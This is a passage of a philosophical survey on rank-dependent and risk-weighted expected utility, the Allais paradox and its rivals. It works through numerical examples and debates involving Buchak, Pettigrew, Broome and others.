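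In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) illustrates the idea with someone who must choose between a dull, stable job (utility 4) and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of making him very rich (7). Broken into steps, the start-up offers a utility of 1 for certain, an 80% chance of 3 more, a 30% chance of another 2 and a 1% chance of another 1. Its expected utility is 4.01, just above the stable job. Weighting the probability of each step by r(p) = p² lowers the start-up's value to 3.10, while r(p) = √p raises it to 4.88.

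Buchak thinks that reasoning from means to ends requires each of these possible benefits to count for something, which is why r must be increasing. But she argues that it doesn't require an 80% chance of a benefit to count for exactly 80% of the benefit. People who care more about what is guaranteed will give that chance less weight, and in her view they aren't mistaken about how to get what they want. Defenders of expected utility disagree, and the dispute can't be resolved from the formula alone.

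### The example agent and the Allais lotteries

Take an agent with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. Both steps, from nothing to $1 million and from there to $5 million, have size 1. The agent values the four Allais lotteries as follows:

- L1: 1² × 1 = 1
- L2: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- L3: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- L4: 0.10² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.02

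It prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, as Allais choosers do. In L2, the 1% chance of nothing has a decision weight of 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199, about twice its probability, while the 10% chance of $5 million has a weight of only 0.01.

The agent shows the Allais pattern for any utility of $5 million between 1.21 and 2.99, with the utilities of the other two outcomes kept at 0 and 1. If v is the utility of $5 million, the agent prefers L1 to L2 when 1 > 0.9801 + 0.01(v − 1), which means v < 2.99. The agent prefers L4 to L3 when 0.01v > 0.0121, which means v > 1.21.

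For a general r, the two conditions are 1 − r(0.99) > r(0.10)(v − 1) and r(0.10)(v − 1) > r(0.11) − r(0.10). Some v satisfies both exactly when

1 − r(0.99) > r(0.11) − r(0.10).

The inequality means that raising a probability from 99% to 100% must matter more than raising it from 10% to 11%. Under expected utility, the two increases matter equally. For the example agent, the first adds 0.0199 to the decision weight and the second adds 0.0021. The inequality holds for every strictly convex r. Allais choosers give much the same reason for their choices.

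If an agent drew from a lottery twice, independently, the chance that both draws were at least as good as a given outcome would be the square of the chance that one was. The example agent, with r(p) = p², therefore values a lottery at the expected utility of the worse of two draws, although it will get only one. An agent with r(p) = p³ uses the worst of three draws, and one with r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)² uses the better of two. The worse of two utilities is their average minus half the gap between them, so the example agent's value for a lottery is also its expected utility minus a penalty for spread, equal to half the average gap between two draws. For L2, the expected utility is 1.09 and the penalty is 0.0999, which again gives 0.9901.

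In the triangle of lotteries, where x is the probability of nothing and y the probability of $5 million, the agent values a lottery at (1 − x)² + y². This is the squared distance from the corner where it is certain to get nothing, so its indifference curves are arcs of circles centered on that corner, rather than the parallel straight lines of expected utility. L2 is slightly closer to the corner than L1, and L4 is further from it than L3.

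The circles also show that the example agent never exhibits the common-ratio effect. Scaling down every chance of winning by the same factor moves all lotteries proportionally towards the "nothing" corner, which leaves their order unchanged. The same is true of any agent with r(p) = pᵃ. If it prefers $1 million for sure to a chance p of $3 million, then u($1M) > pᵃu($3M), and multiplying both chances by c multiplies both sides by cᵃ, which preserves the inequality. Representing both of Allais's patterns therefore requires a different function.

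### The shape of r

If r is convex, like p², the agent gives a benefit proportionally less weight the smaller the chance of getting it. Buchak calls such agents risk-avoidant, and others call them pessimistic. If r is concave, like √p, the agent gives a benefit proportionally more weight the smaller the chance of getting it, and Buchak calls such agents risk-inclined. A convex r makes an agent cautious about money even if every dollar is worth the same to it. Utility and r are therefore separate sources of caution, and many agents presumably have both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares choosing r to a problem of distributive justice, in which an agent decides how much the interests of its luckier possible future selves should count.

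The shape that experimenters report most often is neither convex nor concave. It rises steeply from 0, flattens in the middle and rises steeply again towards 1, like a reversed S. A common formula for it is Drazen Prelec's of 1998,

r(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ),

with γ between 0 and 1. The curve crosses the line r(p) = p at about 0.37, above which it gives chances less than their full weight. The table shows how the decision weight of an outcome with a probability of 1% depends on its rank under different functions. In the middle column, the agent has a 50% chance of something better.

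| Function | Best outcome | Middle outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p (expected utility) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| r(p) = p² (convex) | 0.01% | 1.01% | 1.99% |
| r(p) = √p (concave) | 10% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Prelec's, γ = 0.65 (inverse S) | 6.7% | 0.7% | 4.9% |

An agent with an inverse-S weighting function might buy both lottery tickets and insurance, because it overweights unlikely outcomes at the best and worst extremes. This overweighting depends on rank, since the agent underweights an equally unlikely outcome in the middle of the ranking.

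Prelec's function produces the common-ratio effect. With γ = 0.65 and utility proportional to money, 3,000 for sure beats an 80% chance of 4,000, because r(0.8) is 0.69, which is less than 3,000/4,000, or 0.75. But r(0.2) is 0.88 times r(0.25), so a 20% chance of 4,000 beats a 25% chance of 3,000. The Allais pattern is harder to produce. The function gives a 10% chance of $5 million a weight of 0.18, so an agent with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for $0, $1 million and $5 million would choose L2 and L4. With the other two utilities fixed, the agent shows the Allais pattern only if the utility of $5 million is between about 1.05 and 1.27. A function that fits one of the two effects Allais described may therefore fit the other badly.

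The shape of the weighting function also varies a lot between people. Rablen (2023), in *Loss Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function*, cites abundant evidence for the inverse S but also an experiment in which 83 of 124 subjects had a strictly convex function. People differ particularly in how they treat small probabilities. In insurance experiments, many pay far too much to remove a rare risk, while many others will pay nothing.

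### What prospect theory adds

Prospect theory also assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they already have, and that they are loss averse. Rank-dependent utility needs neither assumption. Cumulative prospect theory therefore splits a lottery at the reference point. It ranks gains from the largest down and losses from the worst up, and each side may have its own weighting function. If losses count twice as much as gains, for example, a person who gives both sides of a fair coin equal weight will turn down a bet to win $110 or lose $100, however wealthy they are.

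Reference points are useful for predicting choices but hard to defend as part of a norm, because a change of wording can move them. *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* (Starmer 2000) describes an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that the safe programme would "save 200", 72% chose it, but only 22% did when told that 400 would die under it. Nobody thinks that both majorities are right. This objection does not apply to Buchak's theory, which has no reference point.

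Loss aversion can nevertheless look exactly like probability weighting. Suppose an agent compares whatever it gets with everything else that the lottery might have given it, and counts shortfalls 1 + λ times as heavily as gains. Using a result of Barseghyan and colleagues from 2018, Rablen shows that the agent's choices fit rank-dependent utility. If it does not otherwise distort probabilities, its weighting function is

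r(p) = p − λp(1 − p).

At λ = 1, where shortfalls count double, this is p². So the example agent would make the same choices among lotteries whether it is a pessimist about risk or takes probabilities at face value and dislikes ending up worse off than it could have been. This is not a problem for a formalist about utility, but anyone who thinks that r measures a real attitude to risk needs evidence beyond the choices.

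### Comonotonic independence

A rank-dependent agent violates independence, but only when the acts involved are not all comonotonic. Two of Savage's acts are "comonotonic" if no state is better than another under one act and worse under the other. *Comonotonic independence* is the sure-thing principle restricted to such acts. If two acts have the same result in some state, and we replace that result with another one in both, the preference between the acts stays the same, provided that all four acts are comonotonic.

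Wakker explains the condition with bets on a die. For an agent with r(p) = p², the decision weights of the six faces, from the best-paid to the worst-paid, are 1/36, 3/36, 5/36, 7/36, 9/36 and 11/36. Suppose two bets rank the faces in the same order and pay the same on the second-best face. If we raise that payment in both bets without making that face the best-paid, the value of each bet rises by 3/36 of the extra utility, and the agent's preference cannot change. If we instead lower the payment so far that the face becomes the worst-paid, its weight rises from 3/36 to 11/36 and the weights of the faces that were below it fall, so the agent's preference may reverse.

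The same thing happens with the Allais tickets. Replacing the common $1 million on tickets 12 to 100 with nothing turns L1 and L2 into L3 and L4. But L2 pays more on ticket 12 than on ticket 1, and L3 does the reverse, so the two are not comonotonic and the restricted principle does not apply. It would apply if tickets 12 to 100 paid $5 million in both lotteries and we raised this to $10 million. Anyone whose preference switched after that change would violate rank-dependent utility as well as expected utility.

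Someone who cares about the worst case can defend the restriction on the grounds that changing the result on 89 tickets changes what the worst case is, and therefore how much ticket 1 matters. But the original argument for independence is that a result the agent would get either way should not affect its choice, and this argument is equally strong whether or not the ranks change. Comonotonic independence is therefore unlikely to appeal to anyone who does not already think that it matters how results are distributed across the whole lottery.

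### What the preferences determine

Buchak proves a representation theorem like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. If an agent's preferences between acts satisfy her axioms, the agent maximises risk-weighted expected utility for exactly one probability function, exactly one risk function r and a utility function that is unique up to scale and zero point. Her axioms replace the sure-thing principle with two weaker conditions.

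Suppose an agent would rather bet on getting the better of two prizes if event A occurs and the worse if event B occurs than the reverse. The condition that fixes the probabilities requires the agent to keep that preference whatever the two prizes are, and whatever happens if neither event occurs. Such an agent treats A as at least as likely as B.

The other condition, comonotonic trade-off consistency, lets us measure utility differences without assuming that weights equal probabilities. An event keeps its weight as long as it keeps its rank. So if two improvements in its result each exactly offset the same change elsewhere, they must be equally large in utility, and the condition requires this equality to hold in every other comparison that respects the ranks. Once we know the utilities, we can work out r from the weight of an event at each rank.

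So a rich enough set of preferences determines how much of an agent's caution comes from u and how much from r, although a single preference for $50 over a coin flip between $0 and $100 could come from either. In *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book, Briggs (2015) points out that Buchak's representation theorem inherits several weaknesses from Savage's. It requires preferences over an implausibly large collection of acts, and it does not cover cases where the choice of act affects how likely the states are. Briggs adds that expected utility theory built on Savage's framework has the same problems. Quiggin's original axioms also had mathematical gaps, but Quiggin and Wakker (1994) showed in *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility* that a minor change repairs them.

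### Other ways to relax independence

Rank-dependent utility is one of many rivals to expected utility. Most of them keep completeness, transitivity, continuity and the preference for dominating lotteries, and weaken only independence. Machina's approach drops independence entirely. The table lists the main rivals.

| Theory | How the agent values a lottery | What remains of independence |
|---|---|---|
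| Rank-dependent utility | Weights depend on probability and rank | It holds as long as the states keep their ranks |
| Weighted utility | Each outcome carries its own weight, which multiplies its probability | If L ∼ M, mixtures of each with a third lottery are still equally good, but possibly at different mixing probabilities |
| Betweenness theories | Indifference curves are straight but not necessarily parallel | A mixture of L and M is never better than both or worse than both |
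| Disappointment aversion (Gul) | Outcomes worse than the lottery's overall value count extra | Betweenness |
| Quadratic utility | The average score of a pair of independent draws | If L ∼ M, then 30% L with 70% M is as good as 70% L with 30% M, and so on for other proportions |
| Local utility (Machina) | Any smooth function of the probabilities | None, though the agent treats very small changes to a lottery as an expected utility maximiser would |

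In weighted utility, each outcome x has a fixed weight g(x), whichever gamble it appears in. A gamble's value is the sum of p·g(x)·u(x) over all its outcomes, divided by the sum of p·g(x), where p is the outcome's probability and u(x) its utility. For example, an agent makes the Allais choices if winning nothing has utility 0 and weight 12, and the two prizes have utilities 1 and 2 and weight 1 each. The agent's indifference lines fan out from a single point outside the probability triangle. Starmer doubts that the axiom behind the theory has much intuitive appeal and suspects that theorists adopted it because the mathematics is simple.

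Betweenness is easier to motivate. If two lotteries are equally good, it seems an agent should not mind letting a coin decide which one it gets. The example agent is indifferent between $1 million for sure and a 70.7% chance of $5 million, each worth 1, but it values an even mixture of the two at only 0.85. In the triangle, the straight line between two points on a circle runs inside the circle, closer to "nothing". Every agent with a strictly convex r dislikes some mixtures in this way. Critics can object that such an agent might pay to avoid a coin toss between options it considers equally good.

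Faruk Gul's 1991 theory satisfies betweenness. For lotteries with only two outcomes, it predicts the same choices as rank-dependent utility with the convex weighting function r(p) = p/(1 + β(1 − p)), where β is the extra weight on disappointing outcomes. With three or more outcomes, the two theories' predictions can differ. David Bell's 1985 disappointment theory is also rank-dependent only for two-outcome lotteries. According to Rablen, neither Gul's theory nor Bell's can produce an inverse-S weighting function.

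Quadratic utility, which Soo Hong Chew, Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal axiomatised in 1991, overlaps with rank dependence in a different way. An agent with quadratic utility scores every pair of outcomes and averages the score over two independent draws from the gamble. The example agent does this, using the lower of the two utilities as the score. A single set of choices can therefore fit more than one theory in the table.

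Mark Machina's 1982 proposal is the most general. He showed that many results about risk aversion still hold without independence as long as preferences are smooth. He also suggested that agents become more cautious as their lotteries improve, which makes the indifference curves steeper towards the upper left of the triangle and accounts for both of Allais's patterns. His results do not apply to rank-dependent utility, because its preferences are not smooth enough. On a fair coin, the example agent gives the better side a weight of 1/4 and the worse side 3/4. If heads starts out paying more than tails and its payment gradually falls, each unit of utility lost on heads lowers the lottery's value by 1/4 until the two sides pay the same, and by 3/4 after that. Wakker, who favours the theory, counts this sudden change among its most serious intuitive problems. It is not obvious why a unit of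 utility on heads should matter three times as much just because heads now pays slightly less than tails.

### Infinite weight on the worst case

The most extreme form of caution is maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome. Rank-dependent utility reduces to maximin if r(p) = 0 for every p below 1. But this r is not strictly increasing, so the agent ignores how good any outcome is beyond the worst one. It is indifferent between $1 million for sure and an even chance of $1 million or $5 million. This indifference violates both stochastic dominance and Buchak's requirement that every possible benefit count for something.

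Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, keeps r strictly increasing but lets it go to infinity. Stretching r to a different finite range wouldn't affect preferences, just as changing the scale of utility doesn't. One example is r(p) = −ln(1 − p), which starts at 0 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Since r(1) is infinite, the worst outcome gets infinite weight and every other outcome gets finite weight. The agent therefore compares the two lotteries' worst outcomes first. If these are equal, it sets aside the part of the probability scale where the lotteries agree and compares the rest, where all weights are finite.

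Such an agent makes the Allais choices. It takes L1 over L2 because L2 might pay nothing, and no prize can compensate for that. L3 and L4 both have nothing as their worst outcome, so the agent compares them using finite weights. If nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2, L3 is worth −ln(0.89) = 0.117 and L4 is worth 2 × −ln(0.90) = 0.211, so it takes L4. The example agent made the Allais choices only if the utility of $5 million was between 1.21 and 2.99, but this agent makes them whenever that utility exceeds about 1.11.

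Easwaran's rule differs from leximin, a better-known refinement of maximin that compares the worst outcomes, then the next worst, and so on until it finds a difference. A leximin agent cares only about the order of outcomes, while Easwaran's agent also cares how far apart they are once the minimums are equal. Two agents who put infinite weight on the worst case can still disagree. Easwaran compares an even chance of 2 or 0 with a lottery that gives 2, x or 0 with a probability of one third each. An expected utility maximiser is indifferent when x is 1. An agent with the weighting function −ln(1 − p) is indifferent when x is 0.83, and one with tan(πp/2), which also goes to infinity, when x is 0.73. The rule can also put infinite weight on the best outcome, but if the best and worst outcomes both have infinite weight, the agent cannot compare a lottery with the better maximum to one with the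 better minimum, so completeness fails.

With infinite weight at one end only, these preferences violate just two of Buchak's axioms, both of which are there to prevent any outcome from having infinite weight. Easwaran regards the preferences as a limiting case of ordinary risk avoidance. For any single comparison the agent makes between two finite lotteries, some large but finite r also gives the same result. This is a fair defence of the formal rule, but it does not make the preferences reasonable, because no single finite r matches all the agent's comparisons.

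The trouble also affects options with the same worst outcome. Death is a possible outcome of almost anything, so most real choices share the same minimum and depend on the finite weights. With r(p) = −ln(1 − p), those weights respond to the *ratio* between two small risks. Suppose an action raises the chance of death from one in a billion to two in a billion and otherwise brings a certain benefit. An expected utility maximiser accepts if the benefit is worth at least about a billionth of the difference between living and dying. Easwaran's agent demands about 3.5% of that difference, which is far more than the value of a $10 bill on the other side of the road.

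## Separate outcomes and how to describe them

Every theory that relaxes independence lets the importance of one outcome depend on the lottery's other possible outcomes. The most direct argument for independence is that this dependence makes no sense, because only one of the outcomes will happen.

### The argument from separate outcomes

Samuelson (1952), in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom*, put the argument in terms of a coin toss. Suppose that A₁ is at least as good as B₁, and A₂ at least as good as B₂. Then a toss that gives A₁ on heads and A₂ on tails should be at least as good as one that gives B₁ on heads and B₂ on tails. Heads and tails can't both come up, so the prizes on tails have no business affecting a choice between prizes on heads. Spelled out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

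1. Exactly one of a lottery's outcomes will happen.
2. What happens is equally valuable whatever might have happened instead.
3. So the value of an outcome does not depend on the rest of the lottery.
4. A lottery's value consists of what its possible outcomes contribute, and each contributes separately, according to its own value and probability.
5. So if two lotteries give the same result in some case, that case cannot favour either of them.

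The first premise is true by definition, and it is why a lottery's prizes, unlike wine and food, can't complement each other.

The philosopher John Broome defends the second premise by asking how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does. In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) call this premise ethical actualism and point out that it does not lead to the conclusion without something like the fourth premise, which they call separability. The distinction between the two premises matters because people can make the Allais choices for different reasons. Someone who takes the sure million for fear of regret rejects the second premise, since getting nothing is worse for them when they could have had a million. A rank-dependent agent can accept the second premise. The example agent values $1 million at 1 in every lottery, but it rejects the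 fourth premise because the weight it gives that million depends on where the million ranks.

Savage's reply to Allais applies the argument to the hundred tickets. Grouping them by whether the choice makes any difference gives a shorter table:

| Lottery | Tickets 1–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1M | $1M |
| L2 | 10-in-11 chance of $5M | $1M |
| L3 | $1M | nothing |
| L4 | 10-in-11 chance of $5M | nothing |

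Savage's own version had prizes half this size. He noticed that his choice made no difference on tickets 12 to 100, and that on the other eleven both decisions depended on whether he would trade an outright gift for a 10-in-11 chance of five times as much. He preferred the gift, so he switched to L3. He treated this preference as a matter of personal taste. Only the claim that both decisions depend on the same question seemed to him at all objective.

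Someone with other tastes would have to revise the other choice. The example agent values a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million at 2 × (10/11)² = 1.65, well above the 1 it assigns to the gift, so by Savage's reasoning it should keep L4 and give up L1.

If that agent knew that the ticket was between 1 and 11, it would prefer L2, and if it knew that the ticket was above 11, it would be indifferent. Yet without knowing which, it prefers L1. In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) note that Savage introduced his principle informally as the kind of dominance condition this preference violates, and they prove that the formal postulate is equivalent to such a condition. According to Arif Ahmed's review of *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak responds by accepting dominance only for the finest division into cases. Here that makes each ticket its own case, and L2 does not dominate L1 because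 L1 is better on ticket 1.

Ahmed objects that the reasons for accepting dominance at all are reasons for accepting it for any division. Suppose you prefer lottery ticket X to lottery ticket Y, and a coin toss will give you your pick of the two on heads and a fixed third prize on tails. He thinks you should obviously pick X. The example agent doesn't always do so. It prefers an 80% chance of $5 million, worth 1.28, to a sure $1 million, worth 1. But if a coin toss gives it its pick on heads and $1 million on tails, picking the 80% chance leaves it with a lottery worth 0.9² + 0.4² = 0.97, so it picks the $1 million. It can explain that the $1 million on tails made the safe pick a guarantee, which the other pick would have given up. Whether this is a good explanation depends on whether a guarantee can be a reason.

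### Reasons that belong to the whole lottery

Allais and Buchak both think that it can, and that an argument that looks at outcomes one by one will miss it.

Buchak supports this with an account of means-ends reasoning. An agent has to judge how much it values various ends and how likely each action is to bring them about. She argues that these judgments still don't settle what to do when one action guarantees something fairly good and another might lead to something much better. Two people could want money equally and agree about all the odds, yet one might think the best way to pursue money is a small chance of a large payoff, while the other prefers a large chance of a moderate one. Expected utility theorists hold that the one correct answer for everybody is to do best on average. Buchak thinks this claim needs an argument, and that the idea of taking means to one's ends doesn't supply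 one.

She is right that it needs an argument, but Samuelson and Savage offered one. They argued that if each possible outcome contributes separately, the answer is fixed. Calling the matter a choice of strategy does not by itself refute the premise that outcomes contribute separately. But her account does show that someone can reject this premise without being confused about what they want or how likely they are to get it.

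Theories that let global features matter can count them in different ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allais adjusted expected utility for the standard deviation and skewness of a lottery, treating riskiness as one more bad thing to trade off against the rest. Simple versions of this approach go wrong. For example, a free 1% chance of a prize worth 1 has an expected utility of 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.1. An agent that subtracts even a fifth of the standard deviation values this chance at about −0.01, so it would rather have nothing. The rank-dependent formula never values a free chance of a prize below nothing.

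A guaranteed minimum is also harder to find in real life than in a list of prizes. A new millionaire may fall ill the next week. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, hold that Buchak's theory applies only in the "grand world", where each outcome includes everything the agent cares about, and that it does not easily produce the usual Allais choices there. To illustrate the difficulty, suppose that luck in the rest of the example agent's life adds between 0 and 2 to the utility of whatever the agent wins, with every amount equally likely. L1 is then worth 1.67 and L2 1.71, while L3 is worth 0.74 and L4 0.75. The agent takes L2 and L4, as an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would, because a sure million no longer guarantees much. Other weighting functions and kinds of luck give different results. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, defends her treatment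 of the Allais choices, but Thoma and Weisberg find technical and philosophical problems in both her replies.

### Possible selves and different people

Another way to motivate unequal weights is to compare possible future selves to different people. On a coin toss, the example agent gives its unlucky future self three times as much weight as its lucky one, much as an egalitarian might favour the worse-off of two people, which few people consider a calculation error.

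John Rawls complained that utilitarians treat a society like a single person, who may sensibly accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow. That trade makes sense within one life because the same person bears the loss and receives the gain. But in a gamble, the unlucky possible self never receives any of the lucky one's winnings, so in this respect possible selves are as separate as people.

A policy that makes Ann rich at Bob's expense also differs from a gamble on a coin toss because Bob exists and can object to his treatment. If the coin lands heads, there is no unlucky self who had to go without. If it lands tails, the unlucky self is the person who chose the gamble, presumably for reasons he can still recognise.

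The comparison also supports rank-dependent weights only if justice depends on how well off people are relative to each other. Prioritarianism holds instead that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is in absolute terms, regardless of how anybody else is doing. Applied to possible selves, it yields a more sharply curved utility function, whose expectation the agent still maximises. Relative standing matters among real people partly because inequality breeds resentment and lets some people dominate others, which cannot happen among possible selves because they never meet.

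Views based on rank also face a familiar objection in ethics, which is that they can make the choice between helping Ann and helping Bob depend on how well off some third group is, even if nothing we do affects that group. Derek Parfit made a similar objection to judging populations by average welfare, saying that research in Egyptology can't be relevant to whether we should have children. In the Allais problem, the 89 tickets on which both lotteries pay the same correspond to the unaffected group. Anyone who thinks the ancient Egyptians are irrelevant will probably think the same about the tickets, so the comparison mostly turns the disagreement into one about ethics.

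### Redescribing the outcomes

Many defenders of expected utility don't want to call Allais choosers irrational, so they say the lotteries have been described badly. They argue that getting nothing from L2 is worse than simply getting nothing, because the chooser gave up a sure million. If that outcome is labelled "nothing and regret", L2 no longer has the same bad prize as L4, and the choices break no axiom.

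If nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and nothing with regret has a utility of −ρ, then L2 has an expected utility of 1.09 − 0.01ρ. This is below the utility of $1 million only if ρ is greater than 9, so the chooser would have to mind the regret more than nine times as much as they value winning $1 million. If $5 million has a utility of only 1.2, a ρ just above 1 is enough. Regret is therefore a believable explanation for people who see little difference between the two prizes, but not for everyone who makes these choices.

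Regret also depends on what the chooser finds out. On ticket 1, L2 and L4 pay nothing, while their alternatives, L1 and L3, would each have paid $1 million. Anyone who sees the ticket therefore has the same cause for regret in both cases. The cases differ only if people learn what they won but not which ticket came up. Someone who gets nothing from L2 then knows that L1 would have paid, but someone who gets nothing from L4 could hold any of 90 losing tickets, and L3 would have paid on only one of them.

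If regret attaches to particular tickets, preferences between two lotteries can depend on which results fall on the same ticket, as well as on each lottery's probabilities. This conflicts with the reduction principle, which requires acts with the same probabilities of the same outcomes to be equally good. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests that the dispute between Allais and Savage should instead be about this principle and transitivity.

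#### Broome's rule

If any difference makes for a new outcome, every axiom can be defended against every counterexample. Broome gives the example of a tourist who prefers Rome to mountaineering because climbing frightens him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular, but they aren't if staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome.

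Broome's rule is that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. The tourist's preferences are therefore not circular if it is reasonable to care about being a coward, but otherwise they are. In the Allais case, if missing a sure million makes winning nothing worse in a way that a rational person could care about, the outcomes differ and the choices don't violate independence. Otherwise, the chooser has no good reason to treat the two ways of winning nothing differently and has made a mistake.

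This is perhaps too tidy, because it leaves no room for the reason Buchak's chooser gives. She may be indifferent between the two kinds of "nothing" once they have happened. She cares about the guarantee, which she treats as a reason to prefer the lottery and not as part of the prize. Under Broome's rule, this is either a preference between outcomes, which she denies having, or an error. Someone who already accepts that all reasons must come from single outcomes won't mind that, but that assumption is what was in dispute.

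The rule also requires judgements about which preferences are reasonable, but many decision theorists wanted a theory that takes people's ends as given and tests only whether their preferences fit together. Without such judgements, however, the axioms may become trivial, a worry that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to James Dreier. Any pair of choices would satisfy the axioms under some description.

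The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts this consequence. Any behaviour can be made to fit expected utility, he writes, and "this is as it should be", since we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way. His textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, applies this reasoning even to Ellsberg's urn. £1,000 from a bet with known odds may be a better outcome than £1,000 from a bet with unknown odds, perhaps because a liking for known odds saves the effort of estimating unknown ones. On Schwarz's view, expected utility constrains choices only when combined with some account of what the agent wants. This position is coherent, but it implies that Allais choices alone can neither show that the people who make them are irrational nor refute expected utility.

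#### Preferences over impossible options

Richer descriptions of outcomes also cause problems for the proofs. Savage's theorem assumes that agents have preferences among all the ways of assigning outcomes to states, including acts that nobody could offer. If "$1 million, received with certainty" is an outcome, one of these acts gives it on heads and something else on tails, which is a contradiction. Similarly, "nothing, after giving up a sure million" would have to be a possible prize in L4, where no sure million was available.

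The simpler derivation for lotteries has the same problem. It assumes that each outcome could be had for certain or as a prize in any lottery, but an outcome whose description ties it to one lottery can occur only in that lottery.

Broome is willing to say that people have preferences between things they could never choose between. This is not absurd, since a person may wish to have been born a century earlier. But such preferences don't show up in choices, so they can't provide the observable basis for utility that von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted preferences to provide.

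### Pettigrew's rewriting

Regret explains some Allais choices but not others. In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, Pettigrew (2015) argues that expected utility can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. He assigns utility to an outcome together with the act that produced it, so "$5 million from L2" and "$5 million for sure" are different things with different utilities. He develops this approach in a blog post, *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014).

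In the rank-dependent formula, each outcome contributes its decision weight times its utility. Multiplying and dividing by the probability changes nothing:

πᵢu(xᵢ) = pᵢ × [(πᵢ/pᵢ)u(xᵢ)].

If we call the part in square brackets u*, the lottery's value is the expectation of u*. In L2, the example agent gives the 89% chance of $1 million a decision weight of 0.9701, so its u* is 0.9701/0.89 = 1.09. The 10% chance of $5 million has a weight of 0.01, so its u* is (0.01/0.10) × 2 = 0.2. Getting nothing has a u* of 0. The expectation is 0.89 × 1.09 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.9901, the same value the weighting formula gave.

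Without further restrictions, a rewriting like this could fit any ranking of acts with any probabilities, because each pair of outcome and act occurs in only one act. We could then infer nothing about one preference from another. Buchak calls this problem belief and desire proliferation. Pettigrew avoids it by requiring u* to be the utility of getting the same outcome for sure, multiplied by a factor that comes from a single weighting function. Given Buchak's axioms, the probabilities are then unique, and u* is as unique as the utility function it comes from.

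Buchak had thought that no such scheme could be both restricted enough and consistent, because of ties. Suppose that two outcomes have equal utility and probabilities of 20% and 10%, and that there is a 40% chance of something better. With r(p) = p², ranking the first outcome lower gives the two outcomes factors of 1.2 and 0.9, but ranking it higher gives 1.0 and 1.3. Pettigrew treats tied outcomes as one, which gives both a factor of 1.1. Buchak grants in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that this answers her original objection.

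She has another. In L2, u* ranks $5 million below $1 million, although the agent would much rather have $5 million. One might reply that "$5 million from L2" is a strange object, and that we have no firm ideas about how it should rank. But the ranking changes with the choice of zero point, which is supposed to be arbitrary. Subtracting 2 from all the ordinary utilities leaves every preference between lotteries as it was, with the following effect on u*:

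| Outcome of L2 | u | u* | u − 2 | u* from u − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | −2 | −3.98 |
| $1 million | 1 | 1.09 | −1 | −1.09 |
| $5 million | 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The $5 million ranks second on the first scale and first on the other. If there is a fact about how the agent ranks these outcomes, u* doesn't represent it. Buchak calls u* a muddle of the agent's attitudes to the prizes and to risk, which her own theory keeps separate.

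Pettigrew's defence is that people must care about acts as well as outcomes anyway. Following Bernard Williams, he holds that someone may rationally regard a death they cause as worse than the same death caused by a firing squad. Buchak wants to assign utilities only to ends, since otherwise the theory no longer describes an agent taking means to its ends. Pettigrew replies that getting the outcome for sure can serve as the pure end, with the act adjusting its value. The analogy with killing is weak where the act has no moral meaning of its own. It is much harder to explain why $1 million should be worth 9% more because it came from L2 than to explain why killing matters.

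Pettigrew wants the rewriting because he thinks an act's value should be an estimate of the utility it will produce, and that good estimates are expectations. Buchak illustrates his argument with a bet that pays 100 units of utility on heads, another that pays 100 on tails, and the option of a sure 50. An expected utility maximiser values each bet at 50, and an agent with r(p) = p² values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other 0, so the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the first agent and 6,250 for the second. The second agent's valuations are therefore further from the truth. As Buchak points out, this doesn't mean the agent will choose a dominated act. A cautious agent can also agree that 50 is the best estimate of what each bet will pay and still rank the bets below a sure 50. The argument works only if ranking acts is the same as estimating their results.

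The rewriting does not change any choices, so it cannot show that Allais choosers are irrational. But it may undermine attempts to infer a utility function from choices, a measurement problem that arises for any agent that weights probabilities.

### Valuing chances

Bradley and Stefánsson also let value depend on more than the prize, but they change the framework to make room for it. They build on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which agents value propositions instead of Savage's acts. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true. Jeffrey's theory does not assume separability, and it does not require preferences over every arbitrary combination of outcomes and states. (Jeffrey himself agreed with Savage that the Allais choices are an error.)

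*Counterfactual Desirability* adds propositions about what would have happened. An agent can then prefer "I got nothing, and would have got nothing anyway" to "I got nothing, and would otherwise have had a million". Expected utility in the narrower sense holds only if the agent satisfies both separability and ethical actualism, and according to the paper, reason requires neither.

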